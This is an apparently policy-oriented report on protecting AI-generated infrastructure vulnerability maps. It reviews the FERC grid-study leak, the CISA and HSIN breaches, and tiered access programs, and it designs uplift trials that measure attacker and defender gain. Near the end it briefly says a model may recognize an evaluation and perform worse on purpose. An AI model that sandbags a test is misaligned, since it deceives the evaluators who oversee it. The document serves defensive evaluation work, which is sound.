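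The table keeps the score for the plan made with confidential data at 80, however good chatbots become. But a thief could give stolen inspection reports to a chatbot and ask it to compare the sites. If that raised the score to 90, the uplift over the better chatbot alone would be 35 points instead of 25. General models could therefore make an agency's raw data more worth stealing and its software less so. An agency that guarded its mapping program but kept the underlying reports on an ordinary shared drive would be giving less protection to the part that needs it more.

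A defender's system might also answer questions that public chatbots refuse. This would help attackers less than it seems, because they can already download models that almost never refuse. But those models may be less capable than the one an agency uses, so a well-made simulation with loose restrictions could still be worth stealing until downloadable models catch up.

An official system may also give an attacker more confidence in its answers. GAO had to check the chatbots' plans through surveillance and expert interviews before calling them viable. Engineers and inspectors have already done much of that checking for a good vulnerability map, so someone who stole it could skip some of the steps that might have exposed them.

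## Who may use these systems and how controls have failed

Confidential data such as inspection reports can make a defender's system worth stealing, so agencies limit who may see that data. In the United States, the limits depend on the information's legal category.

### Classified and merely sensitive information

Classification is the strictest category and applies to government information whose release could damage national security. Only officials with "original classification authority" can impose it. A reader needs both a security clearance, which involves a background check, and a reason to see the particular document.

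Companies own much of the country's infrastructure, and few of their staff hold clearances. The government therefore has categories less strict than classification for information it wants to share with owners but not the public.

| Category | What it covers | Who may see it | Training and paperwork | Penalties for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Government information whose release could damage national security | People with a clearance and a need to know | Background check, nondisclosure agreement and regular training | Loss of clearance or job, or prison |
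| Protected critical infrastructure information | Details that owners voluntarily give DHS | Government staff and contractors with homeland security duties and a need to know | A course, plus a nondisclosure agreement for people outside the federal government | For federal employees, a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal |
| Critical energy infrastructure information | Engineering, vulnerability and design details of energy sites | People with a need to know | A nondisclosure agreement for outsiders | In January 2015, none for outsiders or former federal employees |
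| Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information | Chemical sites' vulnerability assessments and security plans | Authorized users with a need to know | A course | Civil penalties, and discipline for federal employees |

The energy rules covered details that could help someone plan an attack, but not a site's general location, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015). Staff had to label material containing these details and lock it away when they weren't using it. The category was meant to protect documents that companies sent to the regulator. It was less clear how staff should treat a ranking the regulator had produced itself, such as one from a threat-anticipation system.

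### The grid study leak

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the American power grid. In early 2013 its chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, told staff to identify critical substations and simulate what would happen if they failed. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, a senior FERC official wrote that the resulting study "actually approximates and optimizes attacks" and would make "a very nice road map to someone planning such attacks".

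Staff presented their first results in March 2013, and Wellinghoff mentioned the briefing to industry officials the same day. In April he asked for a closed meeting where companies could see maps of the substations and their vulnerabilities. A senior official suggested using generic simulations instead, but Wellinghoff refused. Between June and October, he and his staff described the study to utilities, federal officials and congressional staff. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission later told the Senate that utility chief executives had to sign nondisclosure agreements before attending a June presentation.

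News organizations began reporting on the study in February 2014, and the Wall Street Journal published some of the study's conclusions in March. The newspaper had reviewed a memo, which senators identified in their questions to FERC as an internal email summarizing the study. FERC had treated the slides as critical energy infrastructure information, but it gave the email weaker protection, regarding it only as internal, although it conveyed some of the same findings.

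The inspector general called FERC's controls "severely lacking". Staff labeled versions of the study inconsistently, and parts of it left the building without authorization on a portable device and a personal laptop. FERC had 106 signed nondisclosure agreements, 103 of them from industry, but some federal officials and congressional staff had seen the material without signing one.

Officials had also discussed at least four times between July 2013 and April 2014 whether to classify the study. An executive order requires a decision within 30 days once someone tells an agency that information may be classified. FERC didn't request a formal review until July 2014, partly because it was unclear who could make the decision. FERC had no authority to classify information, and its staff questioned whether the Department of Energy's authority extended to their work.

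#### Wellinghoff's defense

Press reports attributed the information to Wellinghoff, who had left FERC by then. He told the inspector general that he had not released specific information, though he had discussed the vulnerabilities in general terms with at least one journalist. He considered the study unclassified because it drew on public sources, and said nobody had told him otherwise. He had always intended to share it with industry so that owners could better secure their substations.

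Staff disputed Wellinghoff's version of the warnings they had raised, and their emails from the time supported them. The inspector general found no messages in Wellinghoff's email account for the relevant weeks of October and November 2013 and could not determine why, so the two versions were never fully reconciled.

The argument about public sources is weak, as Sean Gorman's map had shown a decade earlier, and the inspector general noted that a combination of public facts can be classified. Wellinghoff's argument that owners needed to know was stronger. Specialists at FERC, the Department of Energy and DHS agreed that classifying the study would keep it from the companies that could act on it. The inspector general replied that the government already had a program to give people in industry clearances. But a utility mainly needs the results for its own substations, and neither side explained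 why so many people needed to see more.

#### How dangerous was the study?

In April 2014 the inspector general issued an urgent warning. Department of Energy experts had concluded that at least one presentation should have been classified from the start, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* (2014). That August the department ruled that the study was unclassified, and both experts agreed after seeing more information from FERC.

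The department based its ruling partly on the study's assumptions. To get the most alarming results, FERC had assumed that demand was at its peak, that every safety system failed and that nobody could restore the substations. The inspector general pointed out that FERC had described the results as potentially devastating when it wanted utilities to improve security, but as "hypothetical" when it asked for a classification decision.

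A study that exaggerates consequences is less useful to an attacker who wants to know how much damage an attack would do. It may still rank the targets correctly, though, and the ranking may be what a thief wants. The ruling therefore shows that the study was less frightening than some officials had thought, but it doesn't show that the study was harmless.

The leak also shows the limits of nondisclosure agreements. Suppose 106 people see a study and each has an independent 1 percent chance of disclosing it:

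P(at least one disclosure) = 1 − 0.99^106 ≈ 0.66

Giving each company only its own results wouldn't change this probability, but a typical leak would then expose one company's weak points instead of the whole country's.

FERC could do little to rule-breakers who had left federal service or never worked in it. The Department of Energy recommended that FERC ask Congress for specific authority to protect such material. In December 2015 Congress exempted the material from public records requests and provided for sanctions against FERC staff who knowingly disclose it without authorization.

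### The CISA intrusion

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a branch of DHS, collected security information from chemical sites through its online Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Sites reported which hazardous chemicals they held and how they stored them. High-risk sites also had to submit assessments of their vulnerabilities and plans to address them. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* adds that the documents described alarms, barriers and cybersecurity controls. RAND found that attackers could rarely get such detailed, current information from public maps.

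Intruders targeted the system from January 23 to 26, 2024. They got into a device used for remote access, installed malicious software on it and returned several times over two days. On January 19, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to deal with flaws in the same product. CISA says it quickly followed its own order, but it learned of the intrusion from an outside researcher and one of its vendors.

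That June, CISA (2024) wrote to the sites that its investigation had found no evidence that the intruders had taken data or gone beyond the device. The data were encrypted, and the intruders' type of access did not expose the keys. CISA still warned that the intruders might have seen vulnerability assessments, security plans and information about people the sites had submitted for terrorism checks.

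An earlier notice to Congress, sent by DHS in April 2024 while the investigation was still under way, was less reassuring. DHS wrote in the notice, which is included in a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2025), that CISA could not rule out access or theft "with a high degree of confidence" because of "limited visibility" within an "antiquated" system. The personal data alone covered 506,191 people. The intruders had also compromised CISA Gateway, a separate system for infrastructure information.

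Finding no evidence that the intruders copied the assessments is more reassuring if the investigation was likely to detect copying. Suppose there was initially a 20 percent chance that they had copied them. If the system's records would reveal copying 95 percent of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance to about 1 percent. If they would reveal it only half the time, the chance is still about 11 percent. CISA's June conclusion deserves more weight than the April notice because it followed more investigation, but further investigation can't recover activity that an old system didn't record.

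The notice also says that much of the information other than the personal data may already have been public. That is plausible for information about some of the chemicals a site held, but much less plausible for a company's own account of gaps in its security.

CISA could have limited the possible damage by keeping less information. Congress had let the chemical security program lapse in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. The letter went to companies that might have submitted information at any time since June 2007. Some of the older assessments were probably out of date, but others may have described weaknesses that still existed.

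### A mistaken setting

In September 2025, news organizations reported that a mistake in a DHS website's settings had given thousands of people access to restricted intelligence. *Sensitive Intel Exposed* (Alger, 2025) summarizes the story, which WIRED broke using an internal memo that the Brennan Center for Justice had obtained. The exposure is a third kind of failure, distinct from break-ins and deliberate leaks by insiders.

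The memo *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (Wainstein, 2024) and the inquiry attached to it describe how a contract developer accidentally opened a restricted section of the Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) to all its users. HSIN lets agencies and companies share sensitive but unclassified information. The restricted section, HSIN-Intel, is only for vetted intelligence professionals who work for government agencies. The developer, who didn't know the network, opened it on March 15, 2023, while trying to fix a warning message. Staff noticed in May while reviewing how people used the site, and restricted it again on May 11.

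By then, people without permission had viewed 439 intelligence products a total of 1,525 times. Private-sector users accounted for 518 of the views and non-US citizens for 46. The users could not download or save anything. Many of the products concerned cybersecurity, and the inquiry doesn't describe any vulnerability maps, so an attacker would probably have gained little. The same mistake on a system that ranked weak points could have been much worse, and people could have viewed the rankings without doing anything suspicious.

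Intruders broke into HSIN in 2026. DiMolfetta's *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (2026) dates the first signs to mid-to-late May. DHS declared a breach on June 4, by which time the intruders had deleted logs and stolen files containing login credentials, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'*. As of July, investigators didn't know whether any information had been copied.

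DHS described the affected system as older and unclassified. Warner (2026) replied in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Breach of DHS Information-Sharing Network* that its information was still "highly sensitive". HSIN was then supporting security for the soccer World Cup. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* that the Government Accountability Office plans to examine the breach and is expected to criticize DHS for telling Congress late.

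### Giving vetted defenders access first

AI companies face a similar problem with models that are good at finding software flaws, and some have begun by giving them only to selected defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave a group including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase access to Claude Mythos Preview. Through the same program, Project Glasswing, Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could check their own systems and open-source code.

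The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time the program expanded in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries were due to join once they met the company's security requirements. Unlike a security clearance, this vetting can cover foreign companies and doesn't depend on a government background check. But a private company decides who qualifies, and ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic didn't name the new partners.

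FERC studied the grid centrally and then showed the results to owners. Glasswing partners instead receive the tool and use it on their own systems, so nobody has to circulate a list of everyone's weaknesses. Owners of physical sites could do the same with threat-anticipation software. They would miss weaknesses that appear only in several companies' combined data, such as the shared cables in Gorman's map, so an agency would still need to do some of the work centrally.

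Restricted release gives defenders time but can't stop attackers from using something else. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told Congress that attackers had already found flaws by combining less sophisticated models with purpose-built software, and that they "do not require unprecedented breakthrough model capabilities" (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). A company can restrict only its own models, and OpenAI's latest ones can break into networks too.

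Biologists have applied tiered access to research data. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, studied whether the software that screens DNA orders would recognize dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Other researchers needed the study's data to improve screening, but some of the data could have helped people evade it. The team sorted its data and code by hazard and entrusted the sensitive material to a nonprofit biosecurity organization, which checks who is requesting access and why.

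NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends basing access on the level of risk and argues that managing access also allows oversight of how people use the tools. For a vulnerability map, the full ranking would be the top tier, open only to a few analysts. FERC mostly relied on one tier, in which anyone who signed could see the same presentation.

### What each control can do

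An attacker might enter a system directly, receive leaked output or rebuild the system from public data. No single control works well against all three.

| Control | Outsiders who break in | Insiders who misuse access | People who rebuild the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing site data and rankings separately | Requires a second break-in, unless one login opens both | Helps if few people can see both | Keeps confidential details out of their copy |
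| Coarse outputs | Limits what they can steal from recipients | Limits recipients, but not the analysts who make the rankings | No effect |
| Query logs | Can reveal a break-in if intruders can't delete them | Can deter misuse and identify who did it | No effect |
| Deleting entries after repairs | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to copy | Deletion has no effect, but the repair can make their copy wrong |

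Separating the two systems works only if getting into one doesn't help an intruder get into the other. An intruder with an independent 10 percent chance of getting into each has a 1 percent chance of getting into both, but a 10 percent chance if the same stolen password opens both. This is a practical concern because login credentials have been stolen from HSIN. An agency could also replace site names in a ranking with codes and store the key elsewhere, although someone who knows the industry might recognize a site from its description.

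Releasing only coarse outputs offers limited protection when the potential harm differs gradually from site to site. Suppose attacks on 100 sites would cause 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of harm, and an agency reveals only which 25 sites are the worst. An attacker who picks one of those 25 at random would cause 88 units of harm on average, compared with 50.5 for a random choice among all 100 sites and 100 for the worst site. The coarse list therefore provides about three-quarters of the full ranking's advantage over random choice.

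If the worst site would instead cause 1,000 units, the coarse list gives the attacker only about 7 percent of the benefit, because they would probably miss that site. Agencies should therefore be most reluctant to share exact rankings when a few sites are far worse than the rest, which is also when the owners of those sites most need a private warning.

Logs were only partly useful in these cases. A review of usage uncovered the mistaken setting on HSIN-Intel, and investigators were able to count the improper views. But CISA's records were too limited to rule out theft, and the intruders in 2026 deleted some of HSIN's logs. Logs need to be kept on a separate system, where ordinary users and administrators can't alter them, and somebody has to read them. Even then, they can't show that an authorized user photographed a screen.

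Removing entries once owners had fixed the weaknesses would have been particularly useful for CISA's old database. Removal doesn't affect copies that have already leaked, but a copy that still lists a repaired weakness may mislead a thief. The repair is also the only step in the table that works against someone who rebuilds the system without access to the original.

AI may find weaknesses faster than owners can fix them. ERP Today reports that Anthropic has said the bottleneck in Project Glasswing is now disclosing, verifying and patching flaws. If a system finds 100 weaknesses a month and owners fix 20, 960 will remain unrepaired after a year. Physical repairs are slower still, so a system that searches faster than owners can act mostly produces a longer list of weaknesses, and that list must be protected.

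### What the controls cost police and site owners

Restrictions also keep out people who could use the information. In the HSIN-Intel inquiry, 961 of the 1,525 improper views, or 63 percent, came from federal, state or local government users. According to Wainstein, most of these users could have applied for access, though they might not have received it. Some may only have been curious, but the application process appears to have excluded many officials with a legitimate interest.

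Requirements for clearances, training and locked storage probably burden small organizations most. A large utility can pay someone to handle them, while a small police department may have nobody to spare. If only the chief has access, patrol officers won't know why a site matters. An agency can partly work around this by requesting extra patrols without explaining the site's ranking, but officers who don't know what they are protecting may patrol the wrong part of the site or give the job low priority.

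Site owners who share information take on a risk they can't control. The law required high-risk chemical companies to give CISA their vulnerability assessments. After the intrusion, CISA asked the companies to notify affected workers and visitors because it had never collected their contact details. Companies could refuse, but CISA said those that agreed would do so "without compensation or opportunity to file a claim".

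The formal letter came nearly five months after the intrusion. Owners told sooner that someone might have read their security plans could have changed guard routines or repaired listed weaknesses. Owners who fear long delays may also include less information in future submissions, particularly to voluntary programs, which would make any ranking built from those submissions less accurate.

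## How evaluators could measure the risk

Agencies restrict who may see a vulnerability map, which makes it less useful to police and site owners, but nobody has publicly measured how much a map would help an attacker. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of inversion risk in a working threat-anticipation system either, though an agency could have run one in secret. The closest published work tests whether general AI models help people with biology relevant to weapons.

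*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test whether people could misuse an AI model. Evaluators can ask the model a fixed set of questions, have experts play the attacker, or run a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do with the model to how well others do without it. An uplift trial suits this problem best because planning uplift is measured against the best alternative to the model. NCITE's prank experiments had a control group, but participants only had to describe an idea.

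### Trials of planning and of laboratory work

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND tested language models available in summer 2023 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. Three more teams with different backgrounds also took part.

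Eight experts, half of them in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave provisional scores, met to argue over the highest and lowest, and then scored again. The researchers combined the two kinds of score like this:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. Its viability score was 2.37, the geometric mean of the two, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88. The geometric mean makes sense for attack plans because strength in one area can't make up for failure in the other.

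Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). But the comparison involved only 12 teams, and the 95 percent confidence interval ranges from AI making plans about 1.2 points worse to AI making them 0.8 points better.

Who was on the team seemed to matter more than access to AI. An extra team whose members knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations scored highest. Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to the team's careful reading of published research, not to the model. The team may also have been graded more leniently, because only four experts scored its plan, without the meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

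Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither this study nor a second experiment from the same period was conclusive. One of the models refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, but an agency's own system might refuse fewer. The study is now more useful for its design than as evidence about current AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead of planning. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether participants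 finished three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

People with AI got further than people without it, although they didn't finish more often. They had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it completed the step. An evaluation that recorded only final success would have missed this progress. However, the trial did not include getting materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project.

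The study's main weakness was that few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, expecting 12 and 27 percent. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Collecting predictions in advance is worth copying because it stops people from claiming afterward that they had expected the result.

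By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The trial had only 57 participants, though ten of them answered many questions each, alternating between working with and without AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

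These results are compatible because one trial tested on-screen answers and the other tested practical skill. Choosing a target from a map is desk work, so a trial of a threat-anticipation system could well show a large effect.

### The attacks that safety frameworks leave out

Most uplift trials concern biology partly because AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on the most catastrophic kinds of misuse. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) reviewed the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none treats terrorism as a separate risk area, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of unconventional weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't list terrorism separately either, and the United Nations' guide to AI and violent extremism is voluntary. A bill proposed in the United States would require intelligence officials to report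 every year for six years on terrorists' use of generative AI, but wouldn't require anyone to test a model.

Heath wants regular red-team exercises on terrorism, with both public and confidential reports. Heath runs a company that works on red-teaming and consults for OpenAI and Anthropic, so has some interest in more of it being done. The AI companies ban terrorist use, and OpenAI and Anthropic include extremism in some of their tests. But Heath could find only two public tests from before 2026 that focused on terrorism. Both were academic, and neither was repeated.

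In Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst argued that companies should give conventional and unconventional attacks about equal importance, and consider how likely a threat is as well as how bad it would be. Neither kind is obviously the greater worry. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a conventional attack, each successful attack kills ten people, and AI raises the chance of success from 20 to 25 percent. AI then adds an average of 50 deaths a year. Now suppose one group a decade attempts an unconventional attack that would kill 100,000 people, and AI raises its chance of success from 1 to 2 percent. AI then adds an average of 100 deaths a year. Companies have good reason to worry about the rare attack, but they should measure the risk of the common one too.

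Official advice on misuse testing, such as the guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also written mainly for companies that build general models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites that guidance and adds recommendations, including that evaluators compare any increase in risk with a suitable base case and leave a margin of safety for uncertainty. Both ideas apply to an agency's system. But a police department that buys mapping software isn't an AI developer, and the firm that sells it may be too small to be expected to have a safety framework.

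### A trial on fictional sites

An agency could adapt these methods to a threat-anticipation system. Nobody has published such a trial, so the design and its numbers are hypothetical.

1. Invent a region with 100 sites, a network that connects them and a record of how well each is protected. Write the public documents that such a region would have, such as maps, annual reports and news stories, and a separate set of confidential inspection reports.
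2. Randomly assign participants to one of three groups. One has public sources alone, another also has a general AI model, and the last has both of these and the threat-anticipation system.
3. Ask each participant to choose targets for an imaginary attacker with fixed resources and to explain the choice. Treat the attack itself as an abstract move, as in a board game, with no weapons or methods.
4. Remove any sign of which tools a participant used, mix up the plans and give them to experts to grade.
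5. Give security planners the same three sets of tools, and a fixed budget to protect the same sites.

Fictional sites make the test safer. They also make it more accurate, because the evaluators know the right answer and no participant can have learned it beforehand. However, a general AI model's training data includes a great deal about real places and nothing about invented ones. If the public documents supplied for the fictional sites contain too little detail, the test will understate how well the general model would perform on real sites and overstate how much the agency's system adds. Someone who knows what is publicly available about real sites should check the documents.

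Evaluators should define success before the trial starts. They might count a plan as successful if it would cause at least 80 percent of the greatest harm possible in the fictional region and the experts rate it workable. The evaluators should calculate harm with their own model of the network, not the one inside the system. Otherwise, participants who copied the system's answers would score well even when the system was wrong.

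The general AI model used for comparison should be one that real attackers could use, including downloadable models with few restrictions. Otherwise, the comparison will understate how much general models already help attackers. Evaluators could also test an AI agent planning alone, since the models in Zhang and colleagues' trial often outperformed the people using them. This test would also be cheap enough to repeat for every new model.

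Evaluators should recruit participants with different levels of skill and spread each level evenly across the groups, so that one strong group of planners doesn't decide the result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. An average would hide the differences between them. Insiders need their own test because they may already know the sites and have permission to use the system.

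*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), based on interviews with 16 people who work on uplift trials, describes standard libraries of tasks as one emerging solution to the field's problems. A set of fictional regions could be such a library. Agencies could compare products on the same regions, as long as they kept some regions secret so that vendors couldn't tune their software to them.

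### Attacker gain and defender gain

The trial would produce two results, which the evaluators should report separately:

attacker gain = share of plans that succeed with the system − share that succeed with the best alternative

defender gain = worst possible harm after planning with the best alternative − worst possible harm after planning with the system

| Tools available | Attack plans that succeed | Worst possible harm after defenders spend their budget |
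|---|---|---|
| Public sources | 15% | 70 units |
| Public sources and a general AI model | 20% | 60 units |
| Both of these and the threat-anticipation system | 40% | 30 units |

Here the attacker gain is 20 percentage points and the defender gain is 30 units of harm. If evaluators had compared the system with public sources alone, the gains would have been 25 points and 40 units, but those figures would have included help that anyone can already get from a general model.

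The ratio of defender gain to attacker gain is a poor way to rank products because it hides how large each gain is. The ratio is 1.5 in this case, but a system with an attacker gain of 2 points and a defender gain of 3 units would score the same, despite being far less useful and far less dangerous if attackers got access to it. An agency that can guard its software well might reasonably choose the stronger system, while one that struggles to protect its passwords should probably choose the weaker one.

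The ratio is also unstable when the attacker gain is small. If the weaker system's true attacker gain were 1 point and a trial measured it as 3, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1 because of an error too small to matter. The ratio also doesn't account for who will have the system, since defenders will use it every day and an attacker may never get it. A trial can't estimate the chance of a leak, so the agency would have to judge that from its security tests and record.

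Evaluators could link the two gains by having a new group of attackers use the system's old output to plan against the region after the defenders have spent their budget on protecting it. If the new group's success rate were 22 percent instead of 40, the agency would have more to gain from faster repairs than from tighter secrecy.

The defenders' test can also reveal a model that is performing below its ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may recognize an uplift trial and perform worse in it. If a system built on a language model finds the weakest sites for defenders but not for attackers, evaluators should suspect that it is refusing or underperforming rather than conclude that it lacks the ability.

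### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 20 percent of plans succeed with the best alternative and the evaluators want to detect a rise to 40 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of participants in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

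Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.40 and p is their average, 0.30. The trial therefore needs about 82 people per group, or 246 for the three groups. If participants work in teams of three, each team produces only one plan, so the trial would need 82 teams per group and 738 people in all. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more participants.

| Success with the best alternative | Success with the system | Participants per group |
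|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 20% | 30% | 294 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |

A task that is too hard makes a poor test, as the bottom row shows. Doubling a 5 percent success rate could matter a great deal in real life, but detecting that change takes five times as many people as detecting a doubling from 20 percent. Evaluators should try the task on a small group first and adjust its difficulty. They can also grade partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did, or have each person plan against several regions with different tools.

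A small trial will often fail to detect a real difference. With 20 people per group, evaluators would have only about a 28 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 40 percent. Even Hong and colleagues' trial, the largest of its kind, had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise from roughly 7 to 12 percent.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a small trial. The company, which releases its models for anyone to download, asked ten novices using its own model and ten using a competitor's to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledged that the sample was small and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, yet concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

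The trial couldn't support that conclusion because it compared one model with another and had no group working without AI. Both models could have helped a lot or not at all. The sample was also small. One of the ten people using Reflection AI's model scored above zero, which is consistent with a true share as high as 45 percent. The company had other evidence on biological risk, but this trial adds little to it.

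To show that a system is safe, evaluators must first decide how much attacker gain they would tolerate, then run a trial large enough to rule out a larger gain. Suppose they would tolerate any gain below 10 percentage points, the baseline is 20 percent, and the system adds nothing. They would need about 198 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the gain is below their limit, using a one-sided 5 percent test. That is more than twice as many as they need to detect a 20-point rise. An agency that can't afford a trial this large should publish the range of effects its trial could not rule out, rather than report only that it found no significant difference.

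The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to an account by one of its researchers for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. A planning exercise could cost less because it needs no laboratory. Keeping up with new models may be a bigger problem than cost, since companies released four leading models while the laboratory trial was running. As general models improve, the best alternative to an agency's system changes, so the agency would have to repeat at least the part of its trial that tests the alternative. METR suggests running in-depth trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between.

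### Testing leaks and copies

A trial of the full system can't show how much an attacker would gain from a leaked document or a rebuilt copy. To test leaks, evaluators could give participants a single document instead of the software, such as the full ranking, a coarse list of high-risk sites or a written scenario. They could then calculate how much of the attacker gain remains:

share that survives = (success with the leaked document − success with the best alternative) ÷ attacker gain from the full system

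If 20 percent of plans succeed with the best alternative, 30 percent with a coarse list and 40 percent with the full system, the coarse list provides half of the full system's gain over the alternative. This result would help an agency decide how much detail to send to police and site owners. Defenders should take the same test, because a coarse list may be nearly useless to both attackers and patrol officers. Evaluators could also test a year-old list, made before some of the repairs, to learn how quickly a leaked list loses its value.

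To test whether outsiders can rebuild the system, an agency would have to use real data, in a secure building, with a small vetted team that has never seen the official map. The team would get public sources, published methods, AI tools and a few weeks. Fictional sites wouldn't work because the result would depend on how much information the evaluators put in the invented public documents, rather than on how much is public in reality.

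The agency could then count how many sites appear on both lists. If each list named the worst 25 of 100 sites, chance alone would give an overlap of about six. An overlap of 20 would mean that keeping the map secret protected very little, and that the money for guarding it might be better spent on repairing the sites. An overlap of eight would suggest that most of the difference came from the confidential reports in the official map, though the evaluators would still have to check which list was right. The agency could publish the overlap without naming any sites.

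### Who sees the plans

A trial with 246 participants produces 246 attack plans. The experts' comments may be more sensitive than the plans because they explain what is wrong with each one, so someone who stole both would also know the plans' flaws. Using fictional sites and leaving out weapons and methods removes most of this danger, but a clever way of reasoning about targets could still apply to a real region.

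The experts could record scores without written reasons, but this would make disagreements harder to resolve. The evaluators could keep the plans on a separate system, delete them after an independent check of the results, and stop the trial if a plan turns out to be useful outside the exercise. Participants would still remember what they learned. Recruiting people who already work in security would reduce how much they learn, but the results would be less informative about beginners.

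Even a scoring guide can be sensitive, since it lists what a good plan contains. Reflection AI says it left several key items out of its guide for this reason. That was responsible, but it means readers can't tell how close a high-scoring plan came to being workable. An agency could give the full guide to the graders and publish only a description of it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), offers a way to handle such details. A developer would omit them from its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Developers would also state what results would have changed their conclusions.

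For a threat-anticipation system, the public could see the study's design, the number of participants, and both gains with their margins of error. A legislature's oversight committee could also see results for each type of site and user. Only the graders and a few evaluators would need to see the plans. Thieves who saw a large attacker gain might conclude that the system is worth stealing, so an agency could reasonably delay publishing that figure while it tightened access. But the agency might also want a delay to avoid embarrassment, so the independent body should decide how long it lasts.
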